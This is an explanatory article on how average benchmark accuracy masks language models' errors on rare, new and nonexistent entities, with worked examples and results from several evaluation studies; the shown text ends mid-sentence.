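# How average benchmark accuracy hides language models' failures on rare and first-seen entities

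## How an average score can hide a group of cases that fail

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and answers questions by generating text. Researchers test what a model knows with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They usually report aggregate accuracy, the share of all test questions that the model answered correctly. A model can score well on this measure and still be wrong about most of the obscure people, places, court cases or products that someone might ask about. A benchmark may include few questions about obscure things, so wrong answers to them barely lower the score. Models also tend to know less about these things because they retain best what their training text repeats.

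Researchers use "entity" to mean any named person, place, work, organisation, product or event. When a model lacks a fact about a rare entity, it often gives a specific false answer as fluently as a true one. Many papers call this hallucination. Confabulation is a narrower term for a specific false answer that a model presents as fact because it lacks the true one or cannot retrieve it.

### Closed-book questions and their three outcomes

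The most direct test of what a model has retained is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), without a search engine or any document to read. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) treated this as a stricter variant of question answering, because the model must have memorised whatever it needs. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that every version it tested of a model called nanochat was much more accurate when given a passage from its training data that contained the answer. A closed-book score therefore describes the model alone, and a product that searches the web may do better on the same question.

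*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has good examples of these questions. The benchmark is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024. One question is about the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another is about how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season.

A model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Benchmarks in the SimpleQA style label abstentions "not attempted". Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), an answer gets that label if it admits ignorance, refuses, or is too vague to make a factual claim, while an incomplete answer counts as wrong. Some responses are hard to classify. The grader is usually another language model, and Haas and colleagues tested theirs for consistency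 by having it grade the same responses ten times. Its grades varied on soft refusals and on replies such as one in which a model reported finding no Colombian footballer of the given name and then listed possible reasons.

Aggregate accuracy treats wrong answers and abstentions the same, since neither is correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 20. Its accuracy is 60%. If it instead guesses wrong on those last 20, its accuracy is still 60%, but it has made twice as many false statements. SimpleQA therefore also reports the share correct among attempted questions, which in this example falls from 75% to 60%. It combines that share with accuracy in an F1 score (their harmonic mean), which falls from 66.7% to 60%.

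### Why most names are rare

A few names appear very often in written text, and most appear rarely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Google researchers Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes the information in web-scale text as roughly following a Zipfian or power-law distribution. In the simplest version of such a law, an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common name appears a tenth as often as the most common one.

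Suppose an idealised body of text mentions a million different names and follows the simple law exactly. If the most common name appears a million times, the thousandth appears a thousand times and the last appears once. The top 1,000 names, a tenth of one percent of the list, account for 52% of all mentions, while the bottom 900,000 account for 16%. Real text doesn't fit the law this neatly, but its long tail also holds most of the entities and a small part of the text. For a real model, researchers can count a name's mentions directly if the developer has published the training text. Otherwise, they rely on stand-ins such as page views.

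A benchmark could sensibly sample either mentions, which would make most of its examples about common names, or distinct names, which would make most of them about rare ones.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide the test questions into slices, subsets of cases that share some property, such as the popularity of the entity in question. Let $w_g$ be the share of all questions that fall in slice $g$, and $a_g$ the model's accuracy on that slice. Provided that every question belongs to exactly one slice, aggregate accuracy is

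$$A = \sum_g w_g \, a_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

Suppose 98% of the questions are about common entities and the model gets 3% of these wrong, while the other 2% are about rare entities and it gets 40% of those wrong. If anything short of a correct answer counts as an error, overall accuracy is 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.9626, or 96.3%.

Accuracy on the rare slice barely affects this score. If the model got every rare question wrong, the score would be 95.1%, and if it got every one right, 97.1%. That two-point range is exactly the slice's weight in the average. The average also hides trade-offs between slices. A second model with a 2% error rate on common entities and an 89% error rate on rare ones also scores 96.3%, because a one-point gain on the large slice offsets a 49-point loss on the small one.

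Changing the weights can also change the score of an unchanged model. If the error rates stay at 3% and 40% but the share of rare questions rises from 2% to 10%, the aggregate score falls to 93.3%. It falls to 78.5% when half the questions are rare, and to 63.7% when nine tenths are. If the 100,000 most frequent names in the idealised text above count as common and the rest as rare, this model would score 91% on a test that samples mentions and 64% on a test that samples names. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, and a lawyer or archivist who works only with rare entities should expect 60% accuracy.

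Published benchmarks differ in how much they test niche knowledge. Haas and colleagues note that SimpleQA consists mostly of questions about niche or "tail" knowledge, because its makers wanted a harder test than the older ones that models had mastered. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has 2,104 questions on topics of wide user interest, with answers that appear in Wikipedia, and includes only questions that were difficult for a set of open-source models. A model's score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it will score on the other.

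Even within one benchmark, the mix of questions can be accidental. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, 2.7% of the total and a larger share than the rare entities have in the worked example. Haas and colleagues removed most such repetition. In their last filtering step, they discarded 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, which lowered the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6 without any change to the model.

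A low weight is therefore enough to hide a failing slice. A benchmark made of rare cases can also hide failures, because good results on uncommon entities can raise its average despite poor results on obscure ones. The slice accuracies cannot be recovered from $A$, since infinitely many combinations give the same value. The only remedy is to report each slice's accuracy, which takes more rare cases than an ordinary sample supplies. A slice that makes up 2% of a 1,000-question test, for example, has only 20 questions.

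### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Medical imaging researchers encountered this problem before it became a topic in language model research. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do badly. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) credits them with the phrase, though epidemiologists already had a related term, "spectrum effects".

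The best-known case concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. In a short first version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.) A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The model was therefore worse at detecting the condition in patients who had not yet been treated and could still die of it.

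A second example from the same work fits the weighted sum more neatly because its measure is simply the proportion of real hip fractures that a model detected. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of 38 fractures that were hard to see. By these rates, it missed about twelve fractures in all, and about seven of them were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases.

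Neither example proves that rarity itself caused the failures. Cervical fractures may just be harder to spot, and the drain was a shortcut that the model had learned. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested rarity separately on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small images in 20 classes, each with five subclasses of equal size. They trained a model on only the 20 class labels and then scored each subclass. The worst subclass scored more than 30 points below its class average. They then removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on marine mammals fell from 69% to 65%, while accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%. When they did the same to mountains, accuracy fell 19 points on mountains and 5 points on the class that includes them. This experiment is the closest to the case of rare names, because the only thing that changed was how many examples the model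 had seen. But it tested image classifiers, so it doesn't show how steeply a language model's errors rise with rarity.

A model with a good average score can also do well in every subgroup tested. In a later study of pneumothorax detection, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues found that a more comprehensively trained network did no worse, within a preset margin, in any subgroup they examined than on the whole test set. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension form. Training can apparently remove this kind of failure, but the researchers needed a subgroup analysis to show that it had. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes such analysis as an important requirement for clinical approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

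In medicine, often nobody has recorded the property that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the patient data developers have, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that slicing by recorded attributes misses failures that stem from the image signal itself. An algorithm can look for the groups instead. Hazy Research (2020), a Stanford group, proposed clustering the data to find likely subclasses and then training to improve accuracy on the worst-performing ones. Factual questions are easier to group because the question or its answer usually names the entity, so an evaluator can add an estimate of the entity's popularity later, even to an old benchmark.

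### Right on one try, wrong on the next

An average can also hide inconsistent answers to the same question. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of questions about rare entities. It may get 60% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, or it may get each question right on six tries out of ten. If a random question is asked four times, the chance that all four answers are correct is 60% in the first case and 13% in the second.

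*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 current models. The exam has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that might rename an entity or reorder the clauses. Each model answered each prompt six times. The strict score is the estimated probability that 16 answers, four to each prompt in a family, are all correct. Small lapses lower the score sharply, because a prompt with one wrong answer in six contributes a factor of one third instead of one.

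| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

These five models did best, and their mean on the strict score is 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable because one miss in sixteen fails a whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its score would have fallen from 97.8% to about 70%. It fell only to 92.4% because the model failed nearly the same prompts each time. Even counting a prompt as solved if any of four tries succeeded raised its score only to 97.9%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored half a point lower than Astra on one try and 5.5 points lower on the strict score, since more of its errors were intermittent. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the two is not certain. Averaged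 over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes.

The exam's results are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had already failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which have no bearing on the recall of names. The method is still useful for testing recall, because repeating a question in slightly different words can show whether a model is consistently or only occasionally wrong about a particular entity. An evaluator can't determine this from a single try.

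## What counts as rare, and what counts as first-seen

To show that models fail on rare entities, researchers must first decide which entities are rare. The field has no widely accepted definition of a "long-tail" entity, as Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) note in *TailNLG*, a benchmark for turning database facts into sentences. Researchers choose a popularity measure as an observable stand-in for how often an entity appeared in a model's training data. They rank the entities of a class by that measure and choose a rule for dividing the ranking into head, torso and tail (the most popular, middling and least popular entities). Both choices affect which entities end up in the tail.

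### Ways to measure popularity

The most direct measure of rarity is a count of mentions in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. They used an entity linker, a program that ties each name in a text to an entry in a reference database, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine to process 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are also noisy. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer, 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained neither.

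A simpler approach is to search for the name alone. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) does this for 2,000 entities in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public training data for the OLMo family of models.

Wikipedia page views are easy to obtain and don't require access to training data, which most developers keep private. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used them for these reasons in PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity. But page views measure what people look up in one language over one period. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiDiC, a dataset of rivers, natural disasters and car models, and compared several measures. English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars,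 but at only 0.16 for disasters (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), so a disaster that is obscure to English readers may be well known to Chinese readers.

Incoming links show how well connected an entity is. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) counted how many facts in a large graph point to each entity. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 incoming links, yet each name occurred only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. ESPN is well known, so the text count is probably misleading in this case.

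Another option is to count an entity's statements in Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. These counts partly reflect how the database grew. Fewer than a tenth of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata have an English Wikipedia page, and Braslavski and colleagues suspect mass imports from another database. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that such sources typically make up less than 10% of a model's training text.

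The last common measure comes from the model under test. Perplexity expresses how surprising the model finds a name. If the name consists of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, then

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log P(t_\ell \mid t_1,\dots,t_{\ell-1})\right).$$

Perplexity can serve as a measure of how rare a name is. It is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty, and it tends to be higher for rarer names. It can be calculated without the training data if the developer exposes token probabilities. However, a name like "Grand River" is made of ordinary words, so its perplexity may be low even if the model knows nothing about the river in Michigan. Models also rank names differently, so the set of rare entities may differ from one model to another.

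Some benchmarks combine several measures of rarity. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for example, combines page views, links, graph neighbours and article length. A composite may be less sensitive to the quirks of any one measure, but a low score is harder to interpret.

### How far the measures agree

Published correlations range from strong to near zero. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports one of the strongest, between a popularity score and counts in The Pile, a public training corpus. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports another, between page views and the average log-probability that models give to names. The figures below are all Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree, regardless of the gaps between values.

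| Measures compared | Entities | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus count and popularity score | 525 concepts | 0.814 | *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* |
| Corpus count and page views | The 200 most and 200 least mentioned of each of five types | 0.755 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views and log-probability of the name | Answer options, mean over 22 models | 0.70 | *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* |
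| Wikipedia mentions and page views | 35,868 entities | 0.351 | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* |
| Corpus count and Wikidata count | A large subset of Wikidata | 0.255 | He and colleagues |
| Incoming relations and page views | The same 35,868 entities | 0.235 | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* |
| Corpus count and page views | The 200 least mentioned of each type | 0.101 | Mozafari and colleagues |

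The 0.755 correlation overstates how well page views rank entities, because Mozafari and colleagues started with 5,000 entities of each type and kept only the most and least mentioned. A measure that separated those two groups perfectly but ordered each group at random would score 0.75. Among the least mentioned entities alone, the correlation was 0.003 for people and −0.022 for locations. Page views can apparently separate famous entities from obscure ones, but are close to useless for ranking entities within the obscure group.

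Part of that drop is a statistical effect, since any two measures correlate less strongly over a narrow range. But Mozafari and colleagues found a better signal by repeatedly asking the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular. Among the same obscure entities, the ranking they built from its answers correlated with corpus counts at 0.308, which is still weak. This suggests that a study that finds no trend within the tail may have ranked the entities there badly.

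### Where the head ends and the tail begins

Braslavski and colleagues rank the entities of a class by page views and split the list into three tiers that each receive a third of all views. The top tier, or head, is tiny when views are concentrated on a few entities. It contains 81 of the 40,914 rivers with English Wikipedia pages (0.2%) and 267 of the 7,347 car models (3.6%). The Yangtze and the Rio Grande are in the head, and England's River Yare is in the tail.

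Under this rule, "tail" means something different in each class. The car pages received 349 million views in 2024, and the river pages 62 million. Given those totals, the average tail car must have had at least 17,000 views, while the average river across all tiers had about 1,500. If a model does better on tail cars than on tail rivers, the reason may only be that the cars are better known.

Fixed thresholds avoid this problem. He and colleagues count an entity as high-frequency if it has at least 100,000 mentions in the OLMo training corpus, and their lowest band ends at 1,000. About two thirds of the English-named entities they counted are in the lowest band, and 5% are high-frequency. *RPDR* (2026), a method for answering long-tail questions, uses one threshold on the frequency of the question's subject. These thresholds apply only to a particular corpus. If a developer doubled the training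 text, many entities would cross a threshold without becoming any better known.

Draetta and colleagues use a Pareto cut-off, named after the rule of thumb that a fifth of the items account for 80% of the total. For each category, they find how many Wikidata statements an entity needs to be in that top fifth. London and Google are above the cut-off, while Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, is below it. They then narrow the tail, the entities below the cut-off, to those with a Wikipedia page in only one of English, Italian and Spanish.

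The three rules can disagree enormously. The table applies them to the idealised text of a million names described earlier.

| Rule | Names in the head | Names in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds of all mentions | 68 | about 992,000 |
| Fixed thresholds of 100,000 and 1,000 mentions | 10 | about 999,000 |
| Top fifth of names | 200,000 | 800,000 |

A name with six mentions would be in the head under the last rule and deep in the tail under the other two, so comparing "tail accuracy" between studies means little unless they use the same rule.

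Most datasets also leave out the rarest entities, because researchers need a reliable text to check answers against. RiDiC excludes Wikipedia articles that editors have marked as too short, which leaves 17,783 rivers to sample from. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), a benchmark that prompts models for all the facts they can give about an entity, samples Wikipedia articles at random but requires at least 2,000 characters of text and ten Wikidata statements.

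### Rare entities, rare facts, rare names and hard questions

Connecticut's Pequonnock River, one of the tail rivers in RiDiC, is a rare entity because few texts mention it. Popularity measures are designed to find such entities, but they are much worse at finding rare facts about famous ones, such as the year a well-known town was founded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests models with questions of varying obscurity, found that an entity's prominence helped models a lot with names but only a little with founding dates. Texts about a town's weather, sports teams or buses seldom mention when it was founded. Haas and colleagues' 119 questions about Colombian municipalities were therefore likely to be difficult for two reasons, since many of the towns are obscure and their founding dates are even more obscure.

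Counting the passages that mention both the subject and the answer catches more of these cases. *LMEnt* (2025), which introduces tools for tracing what models learn back to their training text, found that accuracy on PopQA correlated more closely with this count than with page views. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, the count for either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

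Even the joint count doesn't show whether a model recognises a fact more easily in one direction than the other. He and colleagues report that a version of OLMo accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. They also tested 1,005 married couples in which one spouse had at least 100,000 mentions and the other at most 1,000. The model confirmed 33.7% of the marriages when the question named the famous spouse first and 14.6% when it named the obscure one first. All of these marriages were real, so a model that was more likely to say yes whenever the famous name came first would produce the same gap.

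A well-known entity can have a rare name. Few texts use the name Marie-Henri Beyle, but many discuss the novelist under his pen name, Stendhal. A little-known entity can also have a well-known name, as Argentina's Colorado River does. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build databases of facts, notes that "Trump" most likely refers to Donald Trump, while "Donald" more likely refers to Donald Duck. Popularity in this sense is how often a particular name refers to a particular entity. A simple text search overcounts an obscure person with a common name because it includes mentions of every namesake. Mozafari and colleagues removed ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, before they counted.

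A question can be hard even if it involves only famous entities. Naming every Oscar winner in a well-known film requires listing the full cast and checking each person. *DeepAmbigQA* (2025) contains questions of this type with as many as 43 correct answers. A question about a rare entity can also be easy. PopQA includes questions about which country something is in, and a model can often guess the answer from the sound of the name.

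Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are harder for people too. They looked at questions that five people had answered with the relevant text in front of them, and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, where models do worst. One likely reason is that rare entities have short Wikipedia articles, in which the answer is easy to find. The comparison makes it unlikely that the questions themselves are confusing, but it can't show how hard they are to answer from memory, because everyone had the text.

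### When several entities share a name

Wikipedia had articles on eight different Colorado Rivers in September 2025. If a benchmark question asks for the length of the Colorado River and the answer key lists the length of the Argentine one, a model that gives the length of the American river will lose the point. A careful model might ask which river the user means, but the usual grading rules don't count that as correct either. In both cases, the ambiguity of the question is at least partly responsible for the lost point.

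Questions with ambiguous names are common in benchmarks of rare entities. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *LongTailQA*, found that in PopQA and two similar sets, WiTQA and EntityQuestions, 8% to 30% of the long-tail questions name an entity whose name is not unique. An earlier paper, *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used only 82% of EntityQuestions because the other questions had no unique match in Wikidata. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among the 40,914 rivers with English Wikipedia pages, 194 among the 3,706 disasters and 169 among the 7,347 car models, and observed that shared names become more common as popularity falls. Ambiguity therefore makes accuracy on rare entities look worse, compared with accuracy on popular ones, than it really is.

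Xion and colleagues rewrote the questions to make clear which entity each one was about, and accuracy rose by up to 24.7%. Systems that search for documents before answering gained significantly more than plain language models. This is probably because a search for an ambiguous name can return pages about the wrong entity, and a model that relies on them will answer about that entity.

The 24.7% gain is the largest, not a typical one, and it may overstate the effect of ambiguity because a phrase that identifies an entity also gives information about it. For example, "the Colorado River in Argentina" contains the answer to a question about which country the river is in. For closed-book tests, the smaller gains of plain models suggest that shared names explain some errors on rare entities, but probably not most.

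Another solution is to keep the ambiguous names and accept more answers. Half of the 3,600 questions in *DeepAmbigQA* contain names with several valid readings, and a complete response has to cover them. This tests whether a model notices ambiguity, which is a different skill from recalling facts about a rare entity.

### Three kinds of first-seen case

Rarity is a matter of degree, but a case is first-seen when the training data contained nothing usable about it. The fact may have been missing from the training text, the entity may be newer than the text, or the entity may not exist.

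Missing facts are hard to identify. Kandpal and colleagues excluded every question with no matching documents because they thought a count of zero probably meant the entity linker had made a mistake. Their results therefore don't directly measure accuracy at zero. Some first-seen cases must still remain in their data. If only a third of matching documents contain the answer, as in their sample of 300, then about two thirds of the questions with a single match have no answer in that document. The model might have seen the answer in a document the linker missed, or it might never have seen it.

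Entities newer than the training cut-off, the date at which the training text ends, are easier to identify because most have a known date. They can also be popular. RiDiC places Hurricane Beryl among its most popular disasters because many people read about it in 2024. Meta released Llama 3 8B, one of the three models tested on RiDiC, in April of that year, more than two months before the storm formed, so Beryl was a first-seen case for that model. Mozafari and colleagues avoided this overlap by counting page views only up to OLMo's cut-off at the end of 2024. *MINTQA* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also treats new knowledge and long-tail knowledge as separate categories.

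New entities can be numerous and still make up little of the text. In the document stream studied in *The Birth of Collective Memories* (2017), one in ten entities emerged during the period covered, but they accounted for only 1% of mentions. Facts about a well-known entity can also change, as when a company appoints a new chief executive. The model may then give the old answer, which was true when its training text was written. An evaluation should record these outdated answers separately from invented ones.

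There are no facts for a model to know about an entity that doesn't exist. Giordano and Razniewski invented 100 such entities, including the Valdora Strait and an underground railway in Dresden, to see whether models would describe them anyway. A model should say that an invented entity doesn't seem to exist, but admit ignorance about a real one it doesn't know. It can't always tell which kind it has been given. The list also included the iPhone 19 Pro, and a phone with that name could easily go on sale, which would make the invented entity a real, new one.

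A singleton is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data, whereas a first-seen fact does not occur there at all. A model may answer questions about both equally badly, but it could in principle have learned the singleton. Neither a larger model nor better prompting can recover the first-seen fact. The two categories are closely related, because adding or removing one document can move a fact from one to the other, and the number of singletons helps estimate how many facts were never seen.

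## How error grows as entities become rarer

Almost every study that sorts questions by popularity finds that language models do worse on rare entities, but the size of the drop varies widely. In one early test, the share of ChatGPT's statements that passed fact-checking was 64 percentage points lower for the rarest people than for the most common. In a recent test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 lost less than one point. Much of the difference comes from what researchers asked the models to do and what they checked the answers against.

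### Counting the documents, then deleting them

Kandpal and colleagues tested three families of models on quiz questions from TriviaQA and web search questions from Natural Questions. They grouped the questions by how many training documents mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On average, its accuracy rose by at least ten points with each tenfold increase in documents.

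Rare questions may be difficult for some reason other than the lack of matching documents. To test whether the documents mattered, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts, deleted every matching document from C4, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The deletions removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few, with little difference between them.

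The retraining test adds to the correlational evidence because both models were given the same questions, so a question's wording or difficulty can't explain why one model could answer it and the other couldn't. But most of the evidence comes from common facts, since a model can't lose an answer it never learned. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all of a question's documents instead of a few, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy a model gains from the fifth document or the fiftieth. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly weaker overall and probably explains a little of the drop.

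Researchers can control the number of exposures more precisely by inventing the facts. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) adds biographies of made-up people to the training text a set number of times, with new wording each time, and checks whether the model can complete sentences about details such as a person's birthplace. It finds that models learn rare facts more slowly when they train in FP4, a four-bit number format that saves computation. The loss curve, which tracks a model's average prediction error during training, doesn't reveal this slower learning.

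### What larger models gain

Larger models answer more questions about rare facts correctly, but early studies disagreed about how many more. Among the BLOOM models, accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 matching documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count ($R^2 = 0.98$). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy on these questions, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM-176B has. The introduction to the same paper gives $10^{15}$.

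Neither number is a useful forecast. The largest BLOOM model is only about 300 times the size of the smallest, so the line extends far beyond the data. The people had the relevant text in front of them, while the models answered from memory. The line describes models that all trained on the same text, but later developers have used much more. Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more text to help much, because a fact that is rare in one collection tends to be rare in others. Across five public collections, the document counts for the same questions had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

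*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA and found that larger models did almost no better than smaller ones on questions about the least popular entities. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25% of all the questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 35%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, they scored 16% and 19%. These figures imply scores of about 29% and 41% on the remaining 10,000 or so questions. GPT-3 therefore led GPT-Neo by about 13 points on questions about more popular entities but by only 3 on those about the least popular, and its accuracy dropped more between the two groups.

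Even GPT-3's 19% may be an overestimate, because PopQA counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, and some answers are easy to guess. Accuracy on questions about which country something is in was high and showed no trend with popularity, while accuracy on questions about who directed a film rose clearly with popularity. When a model gets a fact wrong, the right answer is often far down its list of candidates. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that when two smaller models gave confident wrong answers to PopQA questions, the start of the right answer had a median rank of 42 in one model's list of possible next tokens and 16 in the other's.

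The two studies probably disagree about model size because their rare questions differ in kind. Natural Questions is mostly about popular subjects, so a question with few matching documents is likely to be about an obscure detail of a well-known subject. The least popular PopQA questions are about obscure subjects. A larger model may learn more details about well-known subjects before it learns anything about obscure ones.

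### Wrong answers and missing answers

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted wrong answers and abstentions separately. They generated 18,171 questions from databases of films, books, academic research and general knowledge, and told 16 models to answer briefly or say "unsure". The tiers follow RiDiC's equal-thirds rule. The paper's hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly. The last row for each model below instead gives wrong answers as a share of attempted questions.

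| Model | Outcome | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4 | Unsure or empty | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong, as a share of attempts | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | Correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Unsure or empty | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |
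| Llama 2 70B | Wrong, as a share of attempts | 65% | 71% | 86% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate was lowest in the tail, but only because it attempted far fewer of those questions. Its answers were less reliable in the tail than in the head. Llama 2 abstained at nearly the same rate in all three tiers, so its share of wrong answers rose as its share of correct answers fell.

The drop was much steeper in some subjects than in others. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of head questions about films, 55.0% of torso questions and 10.9% of tail questions. More than 99.9% of the films in the database are in the tail, so GPT-4 would score close to 10.9% on a test that drew films at random. On books, it scored 22.8%, 24.3% and 16.9%. Larger models didn't do better on the tail here either. The LLaMA models with 33 and 65 billion parameters, from the generation before Llama 2, both answered about 9% of tail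 questions correctly.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the general-knowledge questions by how common the relation was, regardless of the entity, and found no consistent trend across models. One reason they suggest is that databases tend to contain the rarer kinds of fact mainly for well-known entities.

### Longer answers about obscure people and rivers

Many people ask a model for a description instead of a single fact. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. The factual precision of a biography is

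$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{atomic facts that Wikipedia supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in the biography}}.$$

ChatGPT's precision averaged 58%, but fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. These figures exclude the 14% of requests that ChatGPT declined, and the measure doesn't penalise a biography for omitting facts. Precision also fell later in each biography, perhaps because models begin with frequently mentioned facts, such as nationality and profession.

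PerplexityAI, which could search the web, averaged 71% precision, but its precision also halved between the most common people and the rarest. On short questions, by contrast, the GPT-Neo models' accuracy on rare facts was no longer low when Kandpal and colleagues gave them three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. A likely reason for the difference is that a biography needs dozens of facts, and a few good paragraphs may not contain them all.

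Braslavski and colleagues used a similar method for the rivers, natural disasters and car models in RiDiC, with 1,000 entities of each type. A small language model, instead of people, extracted and checked the atomic facts. The table gives the average precision of English responses checked against each entity's own Wikipedia page.

| Entities | Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
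| Rivers | Llama-3-8B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Disasters | Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cars | Llama-3-8B | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

GPT-5's responses averaged 30 atomic facts for famous (head) rivers and 27 for obscure (tail) rivers, but the number of unsupported facts rose from about 8 to about 14 per response.

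GPT-5's overall score for rivers depends on the weight of each tier. Each tier receives a third of all page views, so a test that sampled rivers in proportion to their views would weight the tiers equally and give an average of 0.62. RiDiC itself contains 81 head rivers, 200 torso rivers and 719 tail rivers, which gives

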